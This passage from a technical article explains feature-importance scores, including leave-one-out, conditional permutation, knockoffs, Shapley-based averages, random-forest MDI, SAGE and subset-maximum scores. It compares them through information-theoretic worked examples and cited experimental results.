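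The pump with the duplicate switch D also has two blankets, {A, B, C} and {D, B, C}, but only B and C are strongly relevant. Dropping every feature that scores zero would remove both A and D, leaving 0.75 of the output's 0.954 bits unexplained. An analyst can safely remove any one feature that scores zero, but has to recompute the scores before removing another.

### Refitting, resampling and knockoffs

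The true probabilities are unknown for real data, so practical versions of the score compare the losses of trained models. The loss might be squared error or log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the output that occurred.

The most direct version is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2018. An analyst trains one model on all the features and a second of the same kind on all of them except X_i. The score is the second model's average loss on held-out data minus the first model's. This requires training one additional model per feature, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

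Permutation methods keep a single trained model and change the feature's values instead. The ordinary version shuffles the feature's column across the test data and records how much the loss rises. But when features are correlated, shuffling creates cases that could never occur. *Conditional Feature Importance (CFI)*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, gives an example in which x₁ and x₂ are near copies and the output depends only on x₃. A linear model fitted to such data is roughly 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂ + x₃. The first two terms cancel on the original data, but shuffling either x₁ or x₂ breaks the cancellation, so both useless features look important.

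Conditional permutation avoids this by drawing the replacement value from the feature's distribution given the other features. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, do it in four steps:

1. Train a random forest to predict X_i from the other features.
2. Split each test value of X_i into the forest's prediction and a residual.
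3. Shuffle the residuals between test cases and add them back to the predictions. The new column keeps its relationship to the other features but loses whatever else it showed about the output.
4. Run the original model on the altered data, record the rise in loss for each case, and average over many shuffles.

The third step gives the right distribution only if the residuals are independent of the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that this holds for jointly Gaussian features, but it can fail for others. For example, if a feature is coded as 0 or 1, a prediction plus a residual from another data point is usually neither value. The method still needs a second model for every feature, but they argue that this model can often be simple, since features may come from the same measuring device and be related in a simple way. They also note that data without outputs are usually easier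 to collect.

Conditional predictive impact, which Watson and Wright introduced in 2021, replaces the feature with a knockoff. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the output beyond what the real features carry. The analyst computes the model's loss on each test case with the real feature and with its knockoff, then uses a paired test to check whether the loss is higher on average with the knockoff. One set of knockoffs works for all the features, and the model needs no refitting. Chamma and colleagues warn that even a small mismatch between the knockoffs' distribution and the real one can cause large errors.

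### Which versions estimate conditional mutual information

Under log loss, the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score of X_i equals its CMI when the models with and without X_i are both the best possible. The lowest expected log loss that any model can reach with a set of features S is H(Y|S), which it reaches by predicting the true probabilities of Y given S. Removing X_i therefore raises the lowest expected loss by H(Y|X_−i) − H(Y|X_−i,X_i), which is the CMI.

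Conditional permutation has a different target. The model still treats the replacement value as genuine, so it pays for confidence that the value no longer justifies. If the model's probabilities are correct, the expected rise in log loss is

I(Y;X_i|X_−i) + E[ D( p(y|x_−i) ‖ p(y|x_i,x_−i) ) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)], which is never negative. Both terms are zero when the feature adds nothing, so the score still identifies useless features correctly. Its size can be far too large. Ewald and colleagues point out that for an XOR and a perfect model the score is infinite, because half of the replaced values lead the model to give probability 0 to the true output. The same happens with all three inputs of the pump.

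A simple fix is to average the model's predicted probabilities over many replacement values before computing the loss. The average is p(y|x_−i), and Ewald and colleagues report that the resulting difference in loss equals the CMI for a model with the true probabilities. The two noisy instruments, each right 90% of the time, give finite numbers for comparison.

| Method | Additional model | Target under log loss | Score of the second instrument (bits) |
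|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | output from the other features | CMI | 0.211 |
| Conditional permutation | feature from the other features | CMI plus a penalty for overconfidence | 0.456 |
| Conditional permutation, predictions averaged first | feature from the other features | CMI | 0.211 |
| Conditional predictive impact | knockoff generator | depends on the knockoffs | varies |
| Ordinary permutation | none | not a conditional score | 0.568 |

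The quantity that conditional predictive impact estimates depends on how closely the knockoffs resemble the features they replace. Exact copies of all the features meet both conditions for knockoffs but would give every feature a score of zero.

Under squared error, LOCO instead estimates the total Sobol index, which is the variance that remains in the best prediction once all the other features are known. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove that conditional permutation gives exactly twice this amount, because it compares two independent draws while LOCO compares one draw with its mean, so they halve it to match LOCO. A score of zero means only that the feature does not change the output's expected value. That is enough for conditional independence if the output is coded 0 or 1, but a feature that affects only the spread of a continuous output would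 score zero even though its CMI is positive.

Classification accuracy is an even cruder measure. The second instrument adds 0.211 bits of information, but the best guess is right 90% of the time with or without it.

### Information that survives a corruption

Researchers also spoil inputs in rougher ways, by adding noise or masking parts of them, when a conditional distribution would be too hard to model. Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, show how the resulting loss in predictability relates to the CMI. They consider two inputs of different kinds, such as the image and the text of a meme. Let X̃₁ be a corrupted version of X₁. Adding and subtracting H(Y|X₂) gives

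H(Y|X̃₁,X₂) − H(Y|X₁,X₂) = I(Y;X₁|X₂) − I(Y;X̃₁|X₂)

The left side is the loss in predictability. It understates the CMI of X₁ by the information that the corrupted X₁ still provides about the output, given X₂. X₂ can stand for any number of other features. If the corruption flips the reading of the pump's switch 10% of the time, the corrupted reading still provides 0.398 bits about the output given both power lines. Predictability therefore falls by only 0.352 bits, although the switch's CMI is 0.75 bits. Replacing the reading with a coin toss would remove all of its information, so predictability would fall by the full 0.75 bits.

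The entropies in this identity are those of an ideal predictor that accounts for how the feature was corrupted. A fixed model that treats the corrupted value as real can lose much more, as in conditional permutation, so a measured drop may be above or below the CMI. Kontras and colleagues similarly note that their method, which replaces the unknown entropies with quantities computed from the model's predictions, can introduce an error of either sign.

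They use the identity to design a training objective, not to score features. The model learns to predict well from intact inputs and to make uncertain predictions when one input is corrupted, which pushes it to use the inputs jointly. Accuracy depended heavily on how they corrupted the input. In a synthetic XOR task with a misleading shortcut in the training data, test accuracy was 50% with ordinary training, 68% with random masks, 83% with learned masks, and 100% with masks that covered exactly the XOR signal.

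### Error rates with correlated features

Chamma and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) tested how often these methods flag features that add nothing. They began with 300 simulated cases and 100 Gaussian features in ten blocks, with a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between features in the same block. The output depended on one feature from each of the first five blocks, through linear, nonlinear and product terms. They applied ordinary and conditional permutation to the same kind of neural network and repeated each setting 100 times.

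The two versions ranked the relevant features above the rest about equally well, but they differed in their false positives (type I errors). At a significance threshold of 0.05, a valid test should flag about 5% of the features that add nothing. Conditional permutation stayed at that level throughout, while ordinary permutation exceeded it as the correlation rose. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 50 features, a correlation of 0.8, between 100 and 1,000 cases, and five ways of generating the output. Ordinary permutation still produced too many false positives when given more data.

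A third experiment compared nine methods on 1,000 cases from the same five settings.

| Method | Type I error | Power to detect relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation, neural network | controlled | strong |
| Conditional permutation, random forest | controlled | poor |
| LOCO | controlled | poor |
| Conditional predictive impact with knockoffs | controlled | poor |
| Conditional randomisation test with a linear model | controlled | good only without interactions |
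| Ordinary permutation, neural network | unreliable | strong |
| Older conditional permutation for random forests | unreliable | strong |
| Lazy VI, an approximation to refitting | unreliable | poor |
| One feature at a time, linear model | unreliable | good only without interactions |

The table supports conditioning over ordinary permutation, but it is weaker evidence that resampling is better than refitting. The power of conditional permutation fell from strong to poor when a random forest replaced the neural network, so the choice of predictor mattered at least as much as the choice of score. The study also ran competing methods in their original implementations, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

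Reyero Lobo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect conditional permutation to do better than LOCO. Conditional permutation can recognise a useless feature if just one of its two models is accurate, either the predictor, which then does not rely on the feature, or the model that generates the replacement values. LOCO subtracts the losses of two separately trained models, so their errors have to cancel. In a linear setting, the bias of conditional permutation shrinks with the square of the estimation error, while LOCO's shrinks only in proportion to it.

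They also found a gap in the 2023 study's argument for its p-values. The study treats the score as approximately normal, but for a useless feature the leading random term vanishes and the usual variance estimate no longer applies. They propose a corrected test. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) introduces a test that works with any model and has guarantees that hold in finite samples. All such tests depend on some assumption about the data, since no test of conditional independence can work for every distribution.

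Chamma and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict age, mood, habits and other characteristics of 8,357 volunteers. For age, conditional permutation did not flag 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation had flagged. The researchers attribute this to correlations between brain measurements, though nobody knows which of the 16 were really redundant.

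### Two copies of a vital feature

The main objection to the leave-one-out score is that two copies of a vital feature both score zero. Du and colleagues give the example of an output β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ plus noise, where X₁ and X₂ are identical. Both features score zero however large the coefficients. Near copies have a milder form of the same problem. Chamma and colleagues accept that this follows from the definition of conditional importance and that no better estimator can remove it.

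A score of zero is appropriate for some purposes. For example, someone paying for two identical sensors can safely drop either one. Du and colleagues agree that shared information is redundant when selecting, acquiring or compressing features. But they object to using the score to explain where a prediction comes from, because a reader may conclude that neither copy matters.

One remedy is to score related features as a group. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) defines leave-one-group-out importance, which works like LOCO but removes a whole set of features before refitting. Under log loss, it estimates the CMI of the group given all the features outside it. Grouping A with D restores the switch's 0.75 bits, and grouping all the colour indicators restores the value of colour. This works well when the groups are obvious in advance. When correlated features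 have no clear divisions between them, as with many genes, the scores depend on how the analyst groups them. A group's score also does not show how much each member contributes.

Du and colleagues instead remove the dependence between features before scoring them. Their method, disentangled feature importance, has three stages. The first converts the features X into the same number of independent variables Z, using optimal transport, which finds a way of turning one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. The second computes the leave-one-out score of each Z_j under squared error. The third passes these scores back to the original features, according to how strongly each feature responds to each Z_j:

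score of X_l = Σ_j E[ Var(η(Z)|Z_−j) · (∂S_l/∂z_j)² ]

Here η(Z) is the expected output given Z, and S_l is the expected value of X_l given Z. In the example with identical features, each copy receives the full predictable variance of the output, (β₁ + β₂)² Var(X₁).

The drawback is that a positive score no longer means that a feature adds anything. X₂ gets full credit even if β₂ is zero, because it is identical to X₁. Du and colleagues say that a high score is not a reason to keep a feature in a minimal set. The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs Z. The identical features each get full credit when one component of Z is the shared signal and the other is pure noise. But the symmetric transformation that Du and colleagues analyse for Gaussian features gives two standardised near copies in a linear model about half the credit each. Du and colleagues treat the choice of transformation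 as part of the score's definition, so an analyst has to report it with the results.

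## Averaging over every set of other features

Marginal scores measure a feature's relevance to an observer who knows none of the other features, and leave-one-out scores measure it for an observer who knows all of them. Many observers know only some of the others, and an analyst often has no reason to prefer one conditioning set to another. These scores also fail to divide up the information that the features provide together. The pump's three features together provide 0.954 bits, but their marginal scores add up to 0.646 bits and their leave-one-out scores to 1.25 bits.

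The chain rule divides the total exactly among the features, but each feature's share depends on the order in which the features are added. In the pump example, there are six possible orders. Averaging a feature's share over all orders gives its subset-averaged score. These scores don't depend on the order, and they still add up to the total.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
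| A, B, C | 0.549 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| A, C, B | 0.549 | 0.250 | 0.156 |
| B, A, C | 0.656 | 0.049 | 0.250 |
| C, A, B | 0.656 | 0.250 | 0.049 |
| B, C, A | 0.750 | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| C, B, A | 0.750 | 0.156 | 0.049 |
| Average | 0.651 | 0.151 | 0.151 |

The switch scores 0.65 bits and each power line 0.15, and before rounding the three scores add up to the full 0.954.

### The Shapley value

The same average appears in cooperative game theory. A cooperative game gives every group of players S a value v(S), the amount that the group could earn by itself, and the problem is to divide the earnings of the full group among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's share as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

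φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that a random order puts exactly the members of S before i. Out of n! orders, there are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after i.

To score features, let the players be the features and let v(S) be I(Y;S). By the chain rule, the second bracket is then I(Y;X_i|S), so the Shapley value is a weighted average of the feature's CMI over all conditioning sets. For the switch, the empty set and the set {B, C} each have weight 1/3, and {B} and {C} each have 1/6:

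(1/3)(0.549) + (1/6)(0.656) + (1/6)(0.656) + (1/3)(0.75) = 0.651

The conditioning sets of each size have a total weight of 1/n, as *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) points out. Sets of the same size share that weight equally, so sets of different sizes can have very different weights. With 30 features, the empty set has a weight of 1/30, while any particular set of 15 features has a weight of about one in 2.3 billion.

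The main argument for these weights is that no other rule meets four conditions in every possible game:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full group, here I(Y; all features).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group without them get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

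The conditions allow only one answer because the game can be split into pieces, each of which adds value only when every member of a particular group is present. Players outside the group score zero on that piece, and by symmetry and efficiency its members share the value equally. By additivity, a player's total score is the sum of its scores on the pieces. With v(S) = I(Y;S), the pieces are the marginal scores and the interaction informations. A feature's score is therefore its marginal score, plus half of each pairwise interaction that involves it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. For the switch this is 0.549 + 0.107/2 + 0.107/2 − 0.012/3, or 0.651 after rounding.

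*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) uses a different set of conditions, due to Young, which replaces additivity with strong monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity, if a feature adds at least as much information about one output as about another, whatever else the observer knows, its score for the first output must be at least as high as its score for the second.

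Giving every set the same weight would be simpler but would violate efficiency. In three-bit parity, each input has four conditioning sets and is informative only given both other inputs. Equal weights would give each input 0.25 bits, for a total of 0.75, although the three together provide 1 bit. Shapley weights give each input 1/3 bit.

The average does not distinguish redundancy from synergy. Each input of a two-input XOR scores 0.5 bits, the mean of 0 and 1, and so does each of two exact copies of a fair output bit. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by reporting the contribution from each size of conditioning set. The XOR input's score comes from the set that contains the other input, while the copy's score comes from the empty set.

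Statisticians averaged in this way before machine learning researchers did. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 divided the variance explained by a linear regression among its predictors, using the variance explained by each subset of predictors as that subset's value.

### Random forests with random splits

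The mean decrease of impurity (MDI), a common importance score, approximates the same average, although its inventor did not design it to. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at each node, and a random forest combines many such trees. Impurity measures how mixed the outputs are among the cases at a node, and entropy is one such measure. To score a feature, MDI adds up the drops in impurity at every node that splits on that feature, weighting each drop by the fraction of cases that reach the node, and averages the totals over the trees. Software can compute MDI while growing the forest, with little extra computation.

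*Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) works out what MDI measures in an idealised case. The features and the output are categorical, the impurity is entropy, and the data and the number of trees are unlimited. The trees are totally randomised, meaning that each node splits on a feature drawn at random from those not yet used above it, with one branch for each value. Splitting continues until every feature has been used.

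Any path down such a tree goes through the features in random order. If the features in S lie above a node that splits on X_i, the drop in entropy at that node is the information that X_i adds for one combination of values of S. Weighting each drop by the fraction of cases that reach the node, then summing over the combinations, gives I(Y;X_i|S). Averaging over trees gives each S its Shapley weight. Louppe and colleagues derived the formula directly, and Sutera and colleagues later identified it as the Shapley value of I(Y;S).

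Under these conditions, a feature's MDI is zero only if its CMI is zero given every set of other features, which makes it irrelevant in Kohavi and John's sense. This is because all the weights are positive and no CMI is negative. In Kohavi and John's XOR example, the average separates the weakly relevant features from the irrelevant ones, which the leave-one-out score cannot do. It gives 2/3 of a bit to X₁, 1/6 each to X₂ and its opposite X₄, and zero to X₃ and X₅. Louppe and colleagues also proved that adding irrelevant features doesn't change the other features' scores.

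A totally randomised tree of depth q includes only the terms of the average whose conditioning sets have fewer than q features, so with depth 2 every bit of a three-bit parity would score zero. Relevant features are certain to score above zero only if the depth is at least the number of relevant features.

Louppe and colleagues illustrate the result with a seven-segment display that shows each digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The features are the seven segments, each on or off, and the output is the digit, which has an entropy of 3.32 bits. The table gives Louppe and colleagues' averaged scores, along with marginal and leave-one-out scores calculated from the digit patterns. The last column gives scores from a forest that always chooses the best split.

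| Segment | Alone | Given the other six | Averaged | Best split of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.722 | 0.2 | 0.412 | 0.306 |
| Upper left | 0.971 | 0.2 | 0.581 | 0.799 |
| Upper right | 0.722 | 0.4 | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| Middle | 0.881 | 0.2 | 0.542 | 0.412 |
| Lower left | 0.971 | 0.4 | 0.656 | 0.835 |
| Lower right | 0.469 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| Bottom | 0.881 | 0 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| Total | 5.617 | 1.4 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

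The bottom segment is one of the more informative segments on its own but adds nothing once the other six are known, and its average of 0.372 reflects both. The lower left segment scores highest because it is informative on its own and remains so whichever other segments the observer knows. A simulated forest of 10,000 totally randomised trees matched the formula to within 0.004 bits.

### Forests that choose the best split

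In practice, forests draw K candidate features at random at each node and split on the one that reduces impurity most. With K = 1 the choice is random, and with K equal to the number of features the split always uses the best feature. Any K above 1 causes what Louppe and colleagues call masking, where a strong feature keeps a weaker one from ever being chosen at certain nodes.

On the seven-segment display with K = 7, the first split is always on the upper left or lower left segment, since these tie for most informative alone. The scores of the other five segments therefore never include the information they provide alone. The tree also needs only a few segments to identify the digit, so it never conditions on four or more. As a result, the upper right segment moves above the middle one in the ranking, and the bottom segment moves above the top one.

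Masking can also lower the score of the strongest feature. In the pump example, a forest that always takes the best split starts with the switch, so the switch scores its marginal 0.549 bits. That score leaves out the 0.75 bits the switch provides to an observer who knows the state of both power lines. If the forest breaks ties at random, each line scores 0.203 bits, a third more than its average of 0.151.

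A score of zero no longer shows that a feature is irrelevant. Suppose X₁ determines the output and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁. Totally randomised trees give them almost equal scores, but trees with K = 2 give all the importance to X₁, so X₂ scores zero. With an irrelevant third feature and K still at 2, the only candidates at the top of some trees will be X₂ and the irrelevant feature. Those trees split on X₂ first, so adding the irrelevant feature raises X₂'s score above zero.

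Sutera and colleagues checked which of the Shapley conditions still hold when K is above 1. With fully grown trees, the scores still add up to the total, irrelevant features still score zero, and strongly relevant features still score above zero. Symmetry and strong monotonicity can both fail. In their example, two binary features predict two different outputs, Y₁ and Y₂. X₁ provides more information about Y₁ than about Y₂, both alone (0.091 against 0.002 bits) and given X₂ (0.269 against 0.243). With K = 2, the tree for Y₁ splits on X₁ first, so X₁ scores 0.091. The tree for Y₂ splits on X₂ first, so X₁ scores 0.243 and looks more important for Y₂. Averaging over both contexts gives X₁ 0.180 for Y₁ and 0.123 for Y₂, which is the right order.

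With limited data, a forest cannot measure every CMI, so Louppe and colleagues consider it sensible to favour the splits that look most promising over random ones, even if this introduces some bias. Standard forests also depart from the theory by using two-way splits. A feature with many values can then appear several times on one path, so its score depends on how many values it has.

### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, arrive at the same formula from the losses of a trained model. Their method, Shapley additive global importance or SAGE, works with any model f and computes the Shapley values of

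v_f(S) = E[loss with no features] − E[loss with the features in S]

To find the loss using only the features in S, SAGE averages the model's predictions over the hidden features, given those in S. If the model outputs the true probabilities, this average is p(y|x_S). Its expected log loss is H(Y|S), so v_f(S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) = I(Y;S), and the SAGE values are the subset-averaged scores. Under squared error with an optimal model, the SAGE values are instead the average reductions in the output's remaining variance.

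Most models are not optimal, and a model's excess risk is how much worse it predicts than the best possible model. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), the error in a feature's SAGE value, apart from sampling noise, is a Shapley-weighted average of the differences between excess risk with and without that feature. Excess risk that is the same in both cases therefore cancels out.

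Covert and colleagues tested how well the scores account for predictive power on five datasets: bank marketing, bike rental, credit quality, breast cancer subtypes and handwritten digits. They drew 5,000 random sets of features from each dataset (1,500 for the digits), trained a new model on each set, and correlated the models' performance with the sum of the scores of the features in each set. In these experiments SAGE filled in hidden features as if they were independent of the visible ones, so its scores only approximate the formula.

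| Method | Bank | Bike | Credit | Breast cancer | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Ordinary permutation | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| One feature at a time | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Leave-one-out with refitting | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE has the highest correlation on three datasets, but its lead over the next method is never more than 0.002. The clearest result is that leave-one-out scores fail on the datasets with more features, where removing any one feature barely changes the loss. The test also favors SAGE, since Shapley values are by construction the additive approximation to v_f that minimizes a weighted squared error. In a separate test on the digits, models trained on the pixels that SAGE ranked highest did best, but scoring pixels one at a time was better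 at finding useless ones.

Another experiment used SAGE to find corrupted inputs. Covert and colleagues trained a model on the bank data and then altered one feature in the test set, either shifting the month by one or recording the length of phone calls in seconds or hours instead of minutes. Accuracy fell, and the SAGE value of the altered feature dropped far below its value on clean validation data. Changing the units loses no information, so the feature's true CMI did not change. The fault showed up in the SAGE values because they measure how well this particular model can use the feature.

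A model's weaknesses affect its SAGE values in other ways too. Sutera and colleagues applied SAGE to forests of 1,000 trees on the seven-segment display and got nearly the same scores as with MDI. Both methods showed masking once the trees could choose among several candidate splits.

SAGE comes closer to the true average when the model is better. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this under squared error on simulated data with ten features and known Shapley values. With nonlinear outputs, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.80 and 0.81 for two pretrained networks for tabular data, and between 0.79 and 0.82 for three kinds of boosted trees. A penalised linear model did much worse.

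### Scores for a single case

An analyst may also want to know which features reduced uncertainty for one patient or one loan application. Let x be a single case and x_S its values for the features in S. Sutera and colleagues define the value of S as the drop in entropy for that case:

v(S;x) = H(Y) − H(Y|S = x_S)

A forest can estimate the Shapley values of this game by sending the case down each tree and adding up the changes in impurity wherever the tree splits on the feature. The average of these local scores over the training cases equals the global MDI. In experiments with six datasets, the local scores had mean correlations between 0.84 and 1 with the scores from two established ways of dividing up a forest's prediction.

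Local scores can be negative. In an example from Sutera and colleagues, the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. One value of the only feature makes both outcomes equally likely, which raises the entropy to 1 bit, so that value scores 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 bits. Similarly, when the pump's switch is off and both power lines are live, the switch scores 0.985 bits, but each line scores −0.015 bits because learning that a line is live makes the state of the pump harder to guess.

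*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) explains why an analyst would want to divide the uncertainty of a prediction among the features, as well as the prediction itself. Suppose the output is normally distributed, with feature X as its mean and feature Z as its standard deviation. Shapley values of the predicted mean give all the credit to X, whereas entropy-based scores give credit to Z, which determines how far the prediction can be trusted.

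They compare several games for a single case. One of them uses −H(Y|S = x_S), which differs from Sutera and colleagues' game only by the constant H(Y) and so gives the same scores. Another measures how close the predictive distribution given S is to the one given all the features:

v(S;x) = −D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x_S) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the pump with its switch off and both lines live, this game gives the switch 0.893 bits and each line −0.107. Averaged over all cases, both games give the switch 0.651 bits and each line 0.151.

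The choice of game matters most when a feature reverses a prediction. If the feature lowers the probability of a disease from 0.8 to 0.2, the entropy stays the same, so this step adds nothing to an entropy-based score. In the divergence game, the step adds 1.2 bits if no other feature changes the probability. Watson and colleagues prove that exact cancellations in either game occur only in a negligible set of distributions, but warn that near-cancellations may be common in finite samples.

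Their experiments used another game, which averages the uncertainty of the full model's prediction over the values of the hidden features. This is easier to compute but measures something different. The pump's features always determine its output, so the full model is never uncertain and every feature would score zero in every case.

The scores still helped trace changes in uncertainty. Watson and colleagues added a little noise to one feature in the test sets of four classification datasets, and that feature then received large positive or negative scores. In a simulation, five features affected only the mean of the output and five others affected only its variance. The scores for predicted variance clustered around zero for the first five. When half of the feature values were missing, the area under the curve for ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones was 0.682, where 0.5 is chance.

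Local scores can also be used to estimate the uncertainty of a global score. If the global score is a mean over cases, its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the local scores divided by the square root of the number of cases. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, builds confidence intervals in this way for a version of SAGE that divides up the variance of a model's predictions. In simulations with 500 cases and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time.

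### Causal order, proxies and feature selection

The case for averaging depends on every order of the features being equally reasonable, which an analyst who knows how the features cause one another may dispute. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over sets that fit the causal structure. If a gene affects a blood marker, for example, the analyst might allow only orders in which the gene comes first. The gene then gets credit for whatever information about the disease it shares with the marker. These scores still add up to the total, but they depend on the analyst's causal assumptions.

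Another objection is that averaging can give a proxy a positive score. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the output is the product of two independent standard normal features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, has correlation ρ with Z but plays no part in producing the output. Under squared error, no feature is useful alone, and Q adds nothing once Z is known. Q does improve predictions when W is known and Z is not, so its Shapley value is ρ²/6. With ρ = 0.9, the scores are 0.635 for W, 0.230 for Z and 0.135 for Q.

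*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes SAGE because a feature can score above zero through correlation alone, even when the model ignores it. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not consider this an error. They recommend Shapley scores when several correlated measurements reflect the same underlying quantity and the analyst has to divide the credit among them. They recommend the leave-one-out score for deciding whether to collect one more measurement.

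The credit given to proxies can mislead an analyst who uses the average to choose features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley conditions hold but the scores are unsuitable for selecting a subset. The proxy example becomes another counterexample if we add to the output an independent feature V that contributes 0.1 to its variance. V scores 0.1 and Q scores 0.135, so an analyst who keeps the top three of the four features keeps Q, which adds no information once Z and W are known, and drops V, whose information no other feature carries.

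## Taking the largest or smallest value, or splitting the information into parts

A subset-averaged score changes when the dataset gains a copy of a feature, although the copy adds no information. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* with the same function as the pump, Y = A AND (B OR C). With one reading of the switch, A, the averages are 0.65 bits for the switch and 0.15 for each power line. With four identical readings, each reading scores 0.15 and each power line 0.18, so the power lines rank above the switch.

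### How copies dilute an average

The six features have 720 possible orders, but the gain from B depends only on whether any reading of the switch comes before it and whether C does.

| Before B in the order | Probability | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| neither the switch nor C | 1/6 | 0.049 |
| C only | 1/30 | 0.156 |
| at least one switch reading, but not C | 1/3 | 0.156 |
| at least one switch reading and C | 7/15 | 0.250 |

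Weighting the gains by their probabilities gives B 0.182 bits, and C gets the same by symmetry. The scores must add up to 0.954 bits, so 0.591 bits remain for the four readings, or 0.148 each. Repeating the calculation with fewer readings shows when the order reverses.

| Switch readings in the dataset | Average for each reading | Total for all readings | Average for each power line |
|---|---|---|---|
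| 1 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.618 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.601 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.591 | 0.182 |

Most of the fall comes from dividing one score among several copies. The power lines' scores also rise a little, because with more readings in the dataset, one of them is more likely to come before B, and B is more informative when the state of the switch is known.

Catav and colleagues worry about the case of a scientist who suspects that some mechanism causes a disease and so measures many proteins that the mechanism triggers. The proteins' levels are highly correlated, so the more of them the scientist measures, the less important each one looks.

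### The subset-maximum score

Their alternative is to keep the largest value that a feature reaches with any conditioning set:

score of X_i = max_S I(Y;X_i|S)

They call it marginal contribution feature importance, or MCI. In the pump example, MCI gives 0.75 bits to the switch, 0.75 to each copy of the switch reading, and 0.25 to each power line, however many copies the dataset contains. With only one switch reading, the leave-one-out scores are the same.

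Catav and colleagues derive the score from three axioms, which they state for any measure of predictive value that cannot fall when features are added. With mutual information as that measure, the axioms are:

1. Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least its leave-one-out score.
2. Elimination: removing other features from the dataset never raises a feature's score.
3. Minimalism: no function that satisfies the first two axioms gives any feature a lower score.

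To prove this, let S be any conditioning set for X_i, and suppose we remove every feature except X_i and those in S. In this smaller dataset, the leave-one-out score of X_i is I(Y;X_i|S), so by the first axiom its score is at least that large. By the second axiom, its score in the full dataset is no lower. This holds for every S, so the score must be at least the maximum. The maximum also satisfies the first two axioms, so the third axiom selects it.

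The first two axioms set only a lower bound on each feature's score, so many other scores also satisfy them, such as the full entropy of the output for every feature, or twice the maximum. The minimalism axiom requires each score to equal that lower bound.

The elimination axiom is also the point of disagreement with averaging. Its rationale is that a feature can be informative only in combination with others, as each input of an XOR is, but a feature that has already proved informative should not lose credit because someone measured something else. Anyone who thinks a feature is less important when another can replace it will reject the axiom.

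### Tests on breast-cancer genes

Catav and colleagues compared four scores on gene-activity data from 571 patients, each with one of four breast cancer subtypes. They used 50 genes and measured the value of a set of genes by the cross-validated log loss of a logistic regression trained on that set. For the average and the maximum, they sampled 2^15 random orders of the genes.

The first test was whether genes with known links to breast cancer ranked near the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second was how much the ranking changed when three copies of the top-ranked gene were added, where 0 means no change.

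| Score | Quality, top 3 | Quality, top 10 | Quality, top 20 | Change, top 3 | Change, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset-maximum | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Subset-averaged | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Marginal | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The averaged ranking changed most at the top, where the gene that had been third replaced the copied gene, BCL11A, in first place. The ranking by maximum barely changed. Marginal ranking, which needs only 50 evaluations, did not change at all and was as good as the maximum for the top 3 and top 10. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes have no important synergies. The data therefore show that correlated features harm averaged and leave-one-out scores, but they hardly test the maximum's main advantage over marginal ranking, detecting synergy.

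### Totals, groups and colliders

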